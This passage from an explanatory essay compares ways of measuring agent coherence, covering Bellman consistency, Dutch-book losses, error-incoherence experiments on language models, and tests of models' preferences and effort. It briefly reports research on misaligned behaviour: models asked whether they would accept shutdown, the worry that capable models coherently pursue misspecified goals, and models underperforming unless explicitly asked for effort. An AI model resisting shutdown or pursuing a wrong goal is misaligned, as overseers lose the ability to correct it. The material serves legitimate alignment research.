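In a second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three and four. The best policy's score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9. They attribute the overall fall to the fact that more policies do well when the task is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. When no goal was specified, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so appeared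 to have a narrower goal.

A high score is evidence that an agent has a goal of the kind tested, but a low one may only mean that we tested the wrong kind. Scores are also hard to compare between environments, since the maximum grows with the number of decisions and options. Even within one environment, two almost identical policies can score very differently if a difference in their first step leads them to spend their time in different places. And the method requires running different policies in the environment, which is rarely possible for an ant or a company.

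### Checking values one step at a time

The measures described so far compare behaviour with candidate goals. John Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* describes a test that doesn't require guessing the goal, only assuming that the agent cares about how things end up.

An agent that plans ahead can save effort by keeping a table of how useful each state is for achieving its goal. Wentworth illustrates this with a game in which a player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. On each turn the player can add 2, subtract 1, double the number if it is divisible by 5 (otherwise doubling leaves it unchanged), or apply a rule that halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. The score depends only on the final number, and each final number can be worth any number of points.

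From 23, the player can therefore reach 23, 25, 22 or 70. If the table is right, the value of 23 with five turns left must equal the highest of the values of these four numbers with four turns left. In general, for a state s at time t,

V(s, t) = max V(s′, t + 1),

where s′ ranges over the states that the agent can reach in one step. This is a simple form of the Bellman equation, which engineers and computer scientists use to plan sequences of decisions. We can check it for 23 without looking at the rest of the table, and without knowing how many points each final number earns. If it fails anywhere, the table is wrong for every possible set of points.

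Wentworth extends the test to agents whose values we can't see by asking whether any consistent table would explain their choices. No such table fits an agent that always swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie, for the same reason that no utility function fits the fruit-swapping agent. This assumes that the agent picks at random between options of equal value. If it can break ties in any way, a table can fit, but only if it gives all three foods the same value.

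This test deals with the twitching creature by counting only goals about the final outcome. Wentworth accepts that an agent that fails the test might still be maximising some utility function over its whole history, but he finds this uninteresting because it is true of everything. Allowing rewards along the way would also make the test too easy to pass. If an agent moves from a state worth 5 points to one worth 3, we can always suppose that the step itself earned it 2 points. A commenter on his post objected that these are not the only alternatives. Someone may want to get out of debt eventually and also to act honourably at every step. Such a person could fail Wentworth's test without being confused.

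The test also depends on the environment. Another commenter described a world shaped like a branching tree, where the agent can never return to an earlier state and only one path leads to each state. We can give a high value to every state on the path the agent takes and a low value to all the others. These values explain any choices the agent makes, so every fixed policy passes.

Wentworth writes that his conditions should "weaken well" for agents that are only approximately consistent. He doesn't give a measure, but we can derive one for a game like his. Suppose the table's values for the final states are right, but every earlier value may differ by up to δ from the highest value one step later. With T steps left, these errors can add up to Tδ. An agent that always moves to the state with the highest listed value will finish at most 2Tδ below the best possible result, because the table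 may undervalue the best path by Tδ and overvalue the path taken by the same amount. With errors of half a point and ten turns, the agent loses at most ten points. The largest one-step error is therefore a reasonable measure of incoherence if we can read the table. If we know the agent only from its behaviour, the test still gives only a yes or a no.

### Variation between attempts

In everyday speech, an incoherent person is often one who does something different each time. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher, used a similar sense of the word when he proposed in 2023 that more intelligent agents tend to be more of a "hot mess". He asked one group of people to rank AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and other people to rank them by coherence. Those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. A single ant ranked near the most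 coherent end, and a human near the least coherent.

Sohl-Dickstein put the question about coherence in three ways, which he meant as equivalent: how well a single fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour matched a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A person with many complicated interests may do badly on the first version and well on the third, because those interests needn't conflict. An ant may seem coherent mainly because we can describe its life in one sentence. If we moved it away from its colony, it might keep following trails and touching other ants in ways that no longer helped to feed its queen.

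Sohl-Dickstein also suggested more objective measures, but these have the same problem. For AI systems, he proposed testing how well performance holds up when the task changes slightly. For organisms, he proposed measuring how much of a scarce resource, such as food or time, they devote to activities not directly linked to survival or reproduction. Humans would probably do very well on the first measure, because they adapt easily, and badly on the second, because they play chess and write music. The second measure also fixes the goal in advance. A composer who neglected her health to finish a symphony might be pursuing a single goal consistently, but the measure would count her composing as incoherence.

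Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, present this survey alongside experiments with a precise measure. They give a model the same question many times and split its average error into two parts. The bias is the error in its average answer, and the variance reflects how far individual answers scatter around that average. They define error-incoherence as the variance divided by the total error, after adding up both over all the questions:

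error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ (bias² + variance).

Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A, and a model sometimes answers B. We can write A as (1, 0) and B as (0, 1), and measure errors by squared distance, as in one of the versions Hägele and colleagues tried. A model that always answers B has an error of 2, all of it bias. A model that answers A 80% of the time and B the rest has an average answer of (0.8, 0.2). The squared distance from that average to A is 0.08, which is the bias. The model's total error is 0.2 × 2, or 0.4, so the other 0.32 is variance.

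| How often the model answers correctly | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (always B) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.95 |

In this example, the error-incoherence score equals the model's accuracy, so it rises as the model improves. The model that is always wrong in the same way scores 0, which counts as perfectly coherent, while the one that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. Over a whole set of questions, the score doesn't have to rise with accuracy, because a model may improve by dropping some consistent errors and making others less often. But a rise in error-incoherence can come entirely from better answers.

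Consistency across attempts is also different from coherence as the classical theorems define it. If a forecaster gave 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain every time we asked, her answers would have no variance, but a bookmaker could make ten cents every time by selling her two bets for a total of $1.10, one paying $1 if it rains and the other paying $1 if it doesn't.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included science questions from the GPQA benchmark, general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, software bugs to fix, and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the software tasks, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed and measured how far it was from passing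 them all.

In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain part of this. The researchers therefore also split each model's attempts at the same question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, although their accuracy was about the same. This is better evidence than the comparison between questions, but it doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the variation. A model that had already become confused might both reason for longer and give less consistent answers.

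Telling the models to reason for longer, by contrast, improved their accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced error-incoherence more predictably. With o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to the maximum of 32, while the bias stayed the same. For the example model that is right 80% of the time, averaging four answers at a time would reduce variance from 0.32 to 0.08 and error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. An agent acting in the world often can't use this method, because it can't undo its first attempt and try again.

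The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, a trend that Hägele and colleagues describe as noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger of these models got closer to the lowest point, but bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models learn the right goal faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

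Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper uses "incoherence" both for the ratio it measures and in the ordinary sense. A revised version calls the ratio "error-incoherence", which is clearer. But its abstract still describes larger models as "more incoherent", and the conclusion about accidents still depends on the ordinary sense of the word.

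The objection matters because an agent can pursue one goal in many different ways. A chess player who varies her openings is still trying to win every game, so her results might vary very little even though her moves vary a lot. Hägele and colleagues measure results in the multiple-choice and software tasks, where each question has a right answer or a set of tests to pass. Open-ended questions about safety had no right answer, so they turned each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how widely these were scattered. Sonnet 4 gave a different reply almost every time to a question about being disconnected. A model that refused to be disconnected every time, but gave a new reason each time, might also have shown a lot of variation.

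The choice of tasks also limits what we can learn from the experiments about wrong goals. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the gap between the model's average behaviour and the goal it was trained on, and the gap between that goal and the one its developers intended. They believe the second gap was not significant in their tasks. They worry that it would come to dominate the error when developers specify the training goal badly, because more capable models would pursue the specified goal with less variance and less of the first kind of bias. By their measure, such models would become more coherent as they improved, even though they were pursuing the wrong goal.

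## Whether the measures describe one scale

A measure of coherence that caps a bookmaker's total stakes can rank two forecasters in the opposite order from one that caps the stake on each bet. People who describe coherence as a sliding scale tend to treat such reversals as minor, because they think the measures are imperfect gauges of one underlying property. Sohl-Dickstein made this assumption when his survey presented three descriptions of coherence as versions of a single question. The rival view is that "more coherent than" is at best a partial order, ranking some pairs of agents but not others.

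If coherence is a single scale, like temperature, different measures should rank most agents in the same order. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer may differ by a fraction of a degree, but they put a snowball, a bath and a fresh cup of tea in the same order because both respond to temperature. If coherence only partially orders agents, the measures should agree when one agent does better in every respect, but may disagree when each agent does better in some respects.

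### Comparing without measuring

In *Coherence*, Ram Neta, a philosopher at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, thinks that one set of beliefs or preferences can be more coherent than another even when neither is fully coherent. But he rejects measurement, and sees no reason to believe that this relation ranks every pair of sets. A numerical measure would have to rank every pair, just as a utility function has to rank every pair of options.

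On Neta's account, a set of mental states is coherent to the extent that it obeys the rules of rationality for combinations of such states. One rule forbids believing a claim while disbelieving something one knows follows from it. Others include the probability laws and conditionalisation. Because there are several rules, two agents can fail in different ways. Neta describes a man called Vanya who prefers chocolate to vanilla until he orders chocolate, then prefers vanilla until he orders that. At each moment his preferences fit a utility function, but a café that charged a cent for every changed order could keep charging him forever. The fruit-swapping agent of the money pump has the opposite fault, because its preferences are stable but circular. Neta gives no rule for deciding which failure is worse, and it is hard to see what would settle it.

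He grants that some Dutch books are more dangerous than others to the person who accepts them, and the size of a capped loss can be measured. His objection therefore applies less strongly to measuring violations of a single rule than to combining the results for all the rules into one score.

Neta also relies on a result by the philosophers Moretti and Akiba. They studied measures of how coherent a set of statements is, and proved that every one proposed by then depended on how we divide the information into statements. Suppose someone reports that the roll of a die was even and that it was above 3. One measure divides the probability that both statements are true (1/3) by the product of their separate probabilities (1/2 × 1/2), which gives 1.33. Someone else reports that the roll was a 4 or a 6 and that it was above 3. This conveys the same information, but the score rises to 2. Another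 measure, which divides the probability that both statements are true by the probability that at least one is, rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

These measures concern support between statements, so the result doesn't directly affect the guaranteed loss, which concerns whether an agent's probabilities obey the laws of probability. But the per-bet cap has a similar weakness. If we list "rain" and "no rain" twice each, under different names, the guaranteed loss of the forecaster with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5 doubles from 0.10 to 0.20 under the per-bet cap but stays at 0.05 under the total cap.

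### Values that depend on context

In the LessWrong post *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023), DragonGod questions whether the fully coherent end of the scale is the right point to measure from. DragonGod calls an agent strongly coherent if its decisions come close to maximising the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. DragonGod argues that no human or other animal fits this description, and that their values instead influence decisions in some contexts and not in others.

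Mammals value play, friendship and love for their own sake, although evolution favoured these drives because they helped animals survive and reproduce. This is weak evidence against a single utility function, since such a function can give weight to play and friendship as easily as to anything else. DragonGod labels the whole post low-confidence speculation. The point about context is harder to answer, because it affects what a measure should count as the same option.

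Suppose a woman prefers apples to pears at breakfast and pears to apples at dinner. If the options are "apple" and "pear", her preferences reverse twice a day, and no fixed utility function fits them. If the options are "apple at breakfast", "apple at dinner" and so on, a utility function fits easily. Her coherence score therefore depends on how finely the researcher divides the options. With fine enough divisions, even the twitching creature's behaviour maximises some utility function.

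We could decide between the two descriptions by asking whether she loses anything. She loses nothing if she eats the fruit she chooses at each meal. But if she carries a single fruit on a long hike, and pays a cent to swap it every morning and another to swap it back every evening, she loses two cents a day. A commenter on *Contra “Strong Coherence”* proposed a similar standard, in which an agent becomes more coherent as its context-bound influences stop interfering with one another. It need not become a utility maximiser across all contexts.

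Another commenter argued that systems can only be more or less coherent, since full coherence would take too much computation. DragonGod also accepts a spectrum of goal-directedness, but doubts that intelligent systems naturally end up at the strongly goal-directed end. The two standards, however, give two different spectrums. The woman who eats at each meal is very incoherent if we measure her distance from a single fixed ranking of fruit, but perfectly coherent if we measure how much her breakfasts interfere with her dinners. A further commenter drew the same distinction for neural networks trained to predict text. They are far from coherent if coherence requires a simple, narrowly focused utility function, but arguably quite coherent if it only requires that their behaviour in one context doesn't undermine their behaviour in another.

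### Two scores for the same choices

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (*Incoherent Values?*, 2026) scored language models on several tests at once. They were responding to a 2025 study by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, which reported that language models' choices between pairs of outcomes fit a utility function and are largely transitive. Ajayi and colleagues wanted to know whether these preferences held up when one of the outcomes got better or worse.

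They took a hundred statements from the earlier study and turned each into a ladder of seven versions. A ladder about a recession, for instance, could run from a very deep recession at the bottom to a very mild one at the top. They compared every version with the same thirty other statements, asking each question twenty times and reversing the order of the options half the time. This gave 3,000 curves per model. Each curve shows how often the model chose the ladder statement over one of the thirty others as the ladder statement improved. They tested sixteen configurations, several of which were the same model with and without extended reasoning.

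Strict monotonicity is the share of curves that never fall, so a curve fails if the model chooses, for example, the fifth version less often than the fourth. Isotonic regression finds the closest fit that never reverses direction, and R² is the share of the variation that this fit explains. The mean R² was 0.932, which suggests well-ordered preferences, but only 59.5% of the curves passed the strict test.

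For example, suppose a model chooses the seven versions 2, 4, 7, 10, 9, 15 and 18 times out of 20. The curve fails the strict test because it drops from 10 to 9. Isotonic regression replaces those two numbers with 9.5 and leaves the others unchanged, which gives an R² of 0.997. Changing one of the 140 answers would have been enough for the curve to pass.

Most of the failures in the study were probably larger than this. A curve that passes has an R² of 1 unless it is flat, so the curves that failed must have had an average R² of at least about 0.83 to produce the overall mean. That is well below 0.997 but above the 0.71 of a model that always chooses the fourth, sixth and seventh of the seven versions and never chooses the others.

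The curve can also fall without a preference cycle. When Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to directly compare versions from the same ladder, the models chose the better version 97% of the time. If a model prefers the fifth version to the fourth, usually chooses the fourth over some other statement, and usually chooses that statement over the fifth, its preferences form a cycle. But if it chooses the fourth version over the other statement 90% of the time and the fifth 85% of the time, it usually prefers both versions to that statement, and a single ranking still fits its usual choices.

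The strict test also passes any flat curve, so a model that always chose the ladder statement would get full marks even if it ignored the improvements. This is sometimes the right result, since someone may reasonably prefer saving a life to a pay rise of any size. But a flat curve does not pass a third test, the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which requires reliable evidence of a trend as the statement improves. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest strict score, 80.1%, and the lowest share of curves with a significant trend, 58.0%. Its average curve was nearly flat. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Nano without reasoning had a strict score of only 25.3%, but 86.1% of its curves had a significant trend.

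Strict monotonicity and the trend test have a rank correlation of about −0.58 across the sixteen configurations in the published figures, so models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. The correlation between strict monotonicity and R² is about 0.45, rising to about 0.72 without the base version of GLM-4.5. That model had an R² of 0.964 but a strict monotonicity score of only 10.1%. The researchers read its probabilities directly instead of counting its answers, so even a tiny dip could make a curve fail the strict test.

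They also fitted a simple formula to most of a model's choices and tested how well it predicted the rest. The formula used the position on the ladder and the identity of the other statement, and its accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 with strict monotonicity. These results fit the idea of one scale better than those of the trend test, which arguably measures sensitivity to improvements rather than coherence. But even the closest pairs of tests don't agree well enough to be used interchangeably to compare individual models.

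Scores also varied by subject. Without reasoning, the models passed the strict test on 68% of curves about life and species but only 38% of those about personal freedom. Only four ladders covered the first subject and three the second, so the exact gap is uncertain. Even so, a model's overall score may depend heavily on the mix of subjects.

### Preferences that don't affect effort

All of these scores came from questions in which the model chose between two statements. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) examined whether preferences that look coherent in such questions also guide other behaviour. They asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. The outcomes included saving sixty giant pandas and saving a thousand people of a particular nationality. They fitted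 utilities to most of the choices and used those utilities to predict the rest. The predictions were 94.4% accurate on average, and the lowest accuracy for any model in any area was 88.9%.

They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. For each task, they promised the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its piece won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the task and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the promises.

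The pieces written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Widening the gap in utility between the outcomes made no detectable difference.

The models didn't always do their best. When Zhou and Ackerman added an explicit appeal for effort, the resulting pieces won 76.8% of the time against pieces written without it, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Promising the models an outcome they ranked highly didn't produce better work than the ordinary prompt used in that comparison either. These results might not be surprising if the models had always done their best, because an agent that loses nothing by writing well should do so for even a slightly good outcome.

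The models might also have ignored the sponsor's promise as obvious fiction. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because pieces written under a promise to fund a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against pieces written with no sponsor. The researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, so the models may have been responding to that training rather than to a general ranking of outcomes.

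A model can therefore have highly predictable preferences over outcomes and yet make no visible effort to bring about the ones it prefers. The utility function fitted to its answers accounts for those answers very well but doesn't explain its writing. The experiment doesn't rule out a link between preferences and effort in other settings. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models available, and an AI that can act over days may have more ways to pursue an outcome than writing a better essay.

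### Minds and processes

The same trained language model takes part in many conversations at once, so it isn't obvious whether we should score each conversation separately or the model as a whole.

Two contributors to a LessWrong discussion about whether capable AIs will be coherent disagreed on this question. One treated coherence as a property of minds, and described a coherent mind as one that has no conflicting drives and always acts for the same purposes. The other replied that coherence is a requirement of tasks rather than a property of minds. Any process that completes a long and complicated task has to direct all its steps towards the same result, whether a person, a program or a company carries it out.

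One system can score high by one of these standards and low by the other. Suppose a language model helps a tenant fight an eviction in one conversation and helps the landlord carry it out in another. Each conversation may run for hours, with every letter and calculation serving one client's purpose, so each is highly coherent as a process. But if we treat the network as one mind with preferences about who should live in the flat, it is working against itself. We could avoid this result by supposing that the network only wants to help whoever is asking, but that would again make behaviour coherent by adding the context to the description of the goal.

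The reverse also happens. Suppose three members of a committee each have a consistent ranking of fruit. From best to worst, the first ranks apples, pears, plums; the second ranks pears, plums, apples; and the third ranks plums, apples, pears. By two votes to one, the committee prefers apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples. Although each member is coherent, a committee that settles every choice by majority vote can be led through a cycle of swaps, like the fruit-swapping agent.

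A process can also be more coherent than the mind inside it. A forgetful researcher may finish a long project by writing down the aim and checking every step against it. Similarly, a commenter on *Contra “Strong Coherence”* said that engineers can always put an AI inside a program that checks the AI's plans against a fixed goal, even if this is inefficient.

Size also complicates the comparison. A company with ten employees may waste little effort on internal conflict, while one with ten thousand wastes a great deal but can build an airliner. Another LessWrong contributor has suggested calling the small company's advantage relative coherence, meaning how well the parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. The large company has more absolute coherence, the ability to make many things serve one end. Which company is more coherent depends on which kind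 of coherence is meant.

### What each measure can and cannot detect

Some of the measures are closely related mathematically. For an agenda of n events, the guaranteed loss under the per-bet cap is at least as large as the loss under the total cap, and at most n times as large. This is because the losses are distances, and a sum of n changes is at least as large as the largest change and at most n times as large. A forecaster who is perfectly coherent by one measure is therefore perfectly coherent by the other. Neither measure has a comparable connection to the number of cycles in an agent's preferences.

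The table compares the main measures that give a numerical score. "Zero point" is what a score of zero means.

| Measure | Object | Zero point | Dependence on the agenda | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed loss, total cap | Probabilities at one time | Perfect coherence on the agenda | Never falls when we add events | Everything but the worst part |
| Guaranteed loss, per-bet cap | Probabilities at one time | Perfect coherence on the agenda | Adds up over unrelated events | Whether errors are few and large or many and small |
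| Incoherence ratio | Present and expected later predictions | The present prediction equals the later average | Varies with the task and the planned observation | Updating errors that cancel out |
| Coefficient of consistency | Choices between pairs | As many cycles as possible; 1 means none | A random chooser scores lower on longer lists | Strength of preference; gaps look like cycles |
| Afriat's efficiency index | Purchases | Total waste; 1 means none | Budgets must cross | Mistakes about odds; all but the least wasteful purchase in a cycle |
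| Distance from expected utility (e) | Purchases of bets | Some risk-averse or risk-neutral utility function fits | Sensitive to extreme prices | How often mistakes occur |
| Random-reward ratio | A policy | No reward considered is likely to produce the policy | Varies with the rewards considered | Goals outside that set |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | Behaviour, given a possible goal | The goal predicts no better than a random guess | The maximum grows with the number of decisions and options | Goals about variables left out of the test |
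| Error-incoherence | Repeated answers to the same questions | All error is the same on every attempt | Varies with the questions | Contradictions repeated every time |
| Isotonic R² | Choices as one option improves | A steady curve explains nothing | Varies with the ladder and the comparison statements | Small reversals |
| Strict monotonicity | Choices as one option improves | Every curve falls somewhere | Longer ladders give more chances to fail | Size of reversals; indifference to improvements |
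| Accuracy on held-out choices | Choices between pairs | Every prediction is wrong; a coin flip gets 50% | Higher when the options are far apart | Whether preferences guide other behaviour |

These scores are hard to combine because their zero points mean different things. A guaranteed loss of zero means nothing is wrong with the agent's probabilities, while a goal-directedness of zero means the agent might as well be moving at random. An agent can have both scores if it states perfect probabilities and then ignores them when it acts. Adding or averaging the scores would require a way to convert one into the other, and neither the theorems nor the experiments provide one.

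We can still compare some agents without an exchange rate between the measures. If two agents face the same agenda, and one does at least as well on every measure we care about and better on at least one, we can reasonably call it more coherent by those measures. If each agent does better on a different measure, this rule doesn't rank them.

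## Whether becoming more coherent is an improvement

A dogmatist can be perfectly coherent but further from the truth than an incoherent colleague, so knowing which of two agents is more coherent doesn't tell us whose opinions are better. Still, every incoherent agent may have some way of becoming more coherent that leaves it better off.

In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel (2019) argues that becoming more coherent is an improvement for degrees of belief. According to *Settling the Unsettled*, her reason is that degrees of belief serve to guide action and represent the world, and more coherent ones do both better. Partly in joint work with Glauber De Bona, Staffel showed that an agent with incoherent probabilities can always move towards coherence in a way that lowers its guaranteed loss and makes it more accurate, whatever the truth is. The result requires a suitable measure of distance to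 coherence.

### A gain whatever the truth

Suppose an agent gives A a probability of 0.4 and not-A a probability of 0.5. We again measure inaccuracy by the sum of squared errors. The table compares some possible ways to repair the incoherence.

| Probabilities of A and not-A | Squared error if A is true | Squared error if A is false | Guaranteed loss (total cap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.50 (original) | 0.610 | 0.410 | 0.050 |
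| 0.425 and 0.525 | 0.606 | 0.406 | 0.025 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.605 | 0.405 | 0 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 2.000 | 0 |

Suppose an agent gives A a probability of 0.4 and not-A a probability of 0.5. Raising both by 0.05 makes the agent coherent and reduces its total squared error whether A is true or false. Raising both by half as much also reduces the error in either case, but leaves the agent slightly incoherent. The agent could also become coherent by raising only A, to 0.5, or by becoming certain of A. If A is false, however, the first change increases the error and the second increases it almost fivefold. A coherent agent is sure to be more accurate than the original only if its probability for A is between about 0.448 and 0.453.

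No repair can guarantee an improvement larger than 0.005. Suppose the true chances are 0.45 and 0.55. The original numbers then have an expected squared error of 0.5, and the repaired ones have 0.495. No other numbers can do better than 0.495, because stating the true chances minimises the expected squared error. The average improvement from any repair is therefore at most 0.005, and a guaranteed improvement can't exceed the average one. This limit equals the squared distance from the original numbers to the nearest coherent ones, 0.05² + 0.05². The same equality holds on any finite agenda, so the squared distance measures how much guaranteed accuracy the agent is missing.

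An agent can miss out on less guaranteed accuracy than another and still be less accurate. Someone who gives A a credence of 0.95 and not-A a credence of 0.06 misses out on only 0.00005, but if A is false, her error is about 1.79, more than four times that of the agent who gives them 0.4 and 0.5.

Squared error can also be expressed in money. Suppose a trader offers an agent a ticket that pays one dollar if A is true, at a random price between zero and one dollar. An agent that gives A a probability of x buys the ticket if the price is below x dollars. If A is true, the agent should have bought at every price, and it misses an average profit of (1 − x)²/2 dollars. If A is false, it should never have bought, and it loses an average of x²/2 dollars. With a similar offer on not-A, the agent's average shortfall across both offers is half its total squared error. Moving to 0.45 and 0.55 therefore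 saves our agent a quarter of a cent on average, whether or not A is true. A bookmaker who bought both tickets from the agent at its original prices would make ten cents, so the repair saves the agent forty times as much against an opponent who looks for inconsistencies as against a trader who offers random prices.

### Konek's objection

Konek accepts that a Dutch book reveals a defect in an agent's beliefs, but denies that the size of the guaranteed loss measures how well those beliefs guide action. A conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster can both be perfectly coherent, but we would rather act on the forecaster's probabilities.

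His main example is the man who gives heads and tails 0.2 each but knows that the coin has a 20% chance of landing heads. Moving to 0.5 and 0.5 removes the guaranteed loss and is sure to reduce his squared error, from 0.68 to 0.5. But he might have to choose between option F, which pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and option G, which loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. F is worth 3.8 on average by the true chances, and G is worth 4.6. G is the better choice whenever the probability of heads is below one third.

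Moving both probabilities to 0.5 doesn't help the man with this decision. If he relies on his probability for heads, he chooses correctly now but will wrongly switch to F once that probability passes one third. If he relies on his probability for tails, he wrongly chooses F now and will keep doing so, because that probability would have to pass two thirds before he switched. If he instead leaves heads at 0.2 and raises tails towards 0.8, his choice stays correct if he relies on heads and eventually becomes correct if he relies on tails.

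Halfway along either route, at 0.35 and 0.35 or at 0.2 and 0.5, the guaranteed loss under the total cap is 0.15. The first pair has a squared error of 0.545 whichever way the coin lands. The second has a squared error of 0.29 on tails but 0.89 on heads, which is worse than where he started. Its expected error is 0.41, so someone who knows the chances should prefer it even though it might make him less accurate.

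Staffel (2022) answered Konek and another critic, Branden Fitelson, in *Replies to Fitelson and Konek*. Her book had already limited the claim. As Konek acknowledges, she offers a way to evaluate degrees of belief and doesn't intend it, by itself, to tell a particular person how to change them. She recommends moving directly towards the nearest coherent probabilities only when the agent has no information that favours another route. The coin example therefore doesn't refute her theorem, but it counts against treating a lower guaranteed loss as a practical benefit in itself.

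Konek proposes keeping her strategy but replacing that measure. He scores a set of probabilities by how far the choices based on them fall short of the best ones, averaged over the two-option decisions the agent might face. The tickets with random prices are a simple case. Making some prices more likely than others changes the score. For example, giving extra weight to prices near zero and one dollar produces the logarithmic score, in which the error is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the truth.

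He then proves that an agent can improve both its accuracy and its choices with a single small step towards coherence, provided that the scores used to measure them are similar enough. Suppose the agent gives A 0.9 and not-A 0.2, so both numbers must come down. To be sure of reducing the logarithmic score, it must lower not-A by between 0.89 and 2 times as much as it lowers A. For the spherical score, another common one, the range is 0.38 to 0.85. These ranges don't overlap, so an agent that measures accuracy by one score and practical value by the other has no small step that is sure to improve both. For squared error the range is 0.5 to 1.125, which overlaps with each of the others.

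Konek doesn't try to show that an agent's two scores must be similar, and it is hard to see why they would be. The practical score depends on which decisions the agent is likely to face, so it can change between situations. His proof also covers only an event and its negation. The guarantee for a single score holds, but an agent that values both truth and good choices may have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

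### Three ways to mend a cycle

One way of repairing an agent's incoherent beliefs can be better than another, judged by the truth or by what the agent knows about the chances. There may be no such standard for repairing preferences. The fruit-swapping agent of the money pump prefers a pear to an apple, a plum to a pear, and an apple to a plum. It can become coherent by reversing any one of these preferences.

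| Preference reversed | New ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Pear over apple | Apple, plum, pear |
| Plum over pear | Pear, apple, plum |
| Apple over plum | Plum, pear, apple |

All three repairs end the money pump and change one choice out of three, so neither the agent's losses nor the number of changes is a reason to prefer one repair over another. Each fruit comes first in one of the resulting rankings and last in another. An agent with ten separate cycles of this kind would have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, equally small repairs to choose from.

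We could add a rule, such as reversing the weakest preference. If the agent would pay five dollars to swap an apple for a pear but only a cent to swap a plum for an apple, it seems natural to give up the one-cent preference. But this rule goes beyond coherence, since reversing either of the other two preferences would produce an equally coherent ranking. The rule could also be wrong, because a person may feel strongly about something out of habit and only mildly about something she has thought through carefully.

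This affects the claim by the defender of extrapolation in the 2024 LessWrong exchange that reflection makes a person's values more coherent and better by her own standards. Reflection could remove the cycle. But if she ranks plums first, she will end up with a plum, and she currently prefers an apple. If she ranks apples first, she currently prefers a pear to the apple she will get, and if she ranks pears first, she currently prefers a plum. Whichever ranking she adopts, she will get a fruit she currently likes less than one that another ranking would have given her. All three rankings save her the trader's fee, but Grace's argument casts doubt on whether even that is a gain by her own preferences.

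The order in which she reflects can determine the outcome. Suppose she considers two of the pairs, keeps her preference in each, and works out the third by transitivity. If she starts with apple against pear and pear against plum, she concludes that plums are best and apples worst. If she starts with pear against plum and plum against apple, she ranks apples first and pears last. The remaining choice of pairs leads her to rank pears first, and in all three cases she reasons correctly from preferences she really has.

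In the discussion of *Alignment*, the critic cited an older comment by a user called Marcello, who observed that someone's mood on hearing an argument could affect whether she came to trust it. The defender accepted that values depend in this way on the path people take to them, but replied that people would love many possible futures compared with their present lives, and that picking one of these at random would still be a very good result. Another commenter guessed that a moderate amount of extra thought would lead in a fairly stable direction, even if unlimited thought had no single end point. He compared this to a valley that looks smooth from far away but has many separate hollows, and suggested stopping while the direction was still clear.

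The defender's reply works well for fruit, where nobody would mind much which ranking replaced the cycle. It is less comforting if the cycle involves a marriage, a career and a religious vocation, since each way of removing the cycle could lead to a very different life. All three lives might be good, but judging that requires a standard that coherence doesn't supply.

### Partial repairs that do harm

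Staffel's result concerns an agent that adjusts all its probabilities together. Real people usually notice one inconsistency at a time, and correcting only that one can make matters worse.

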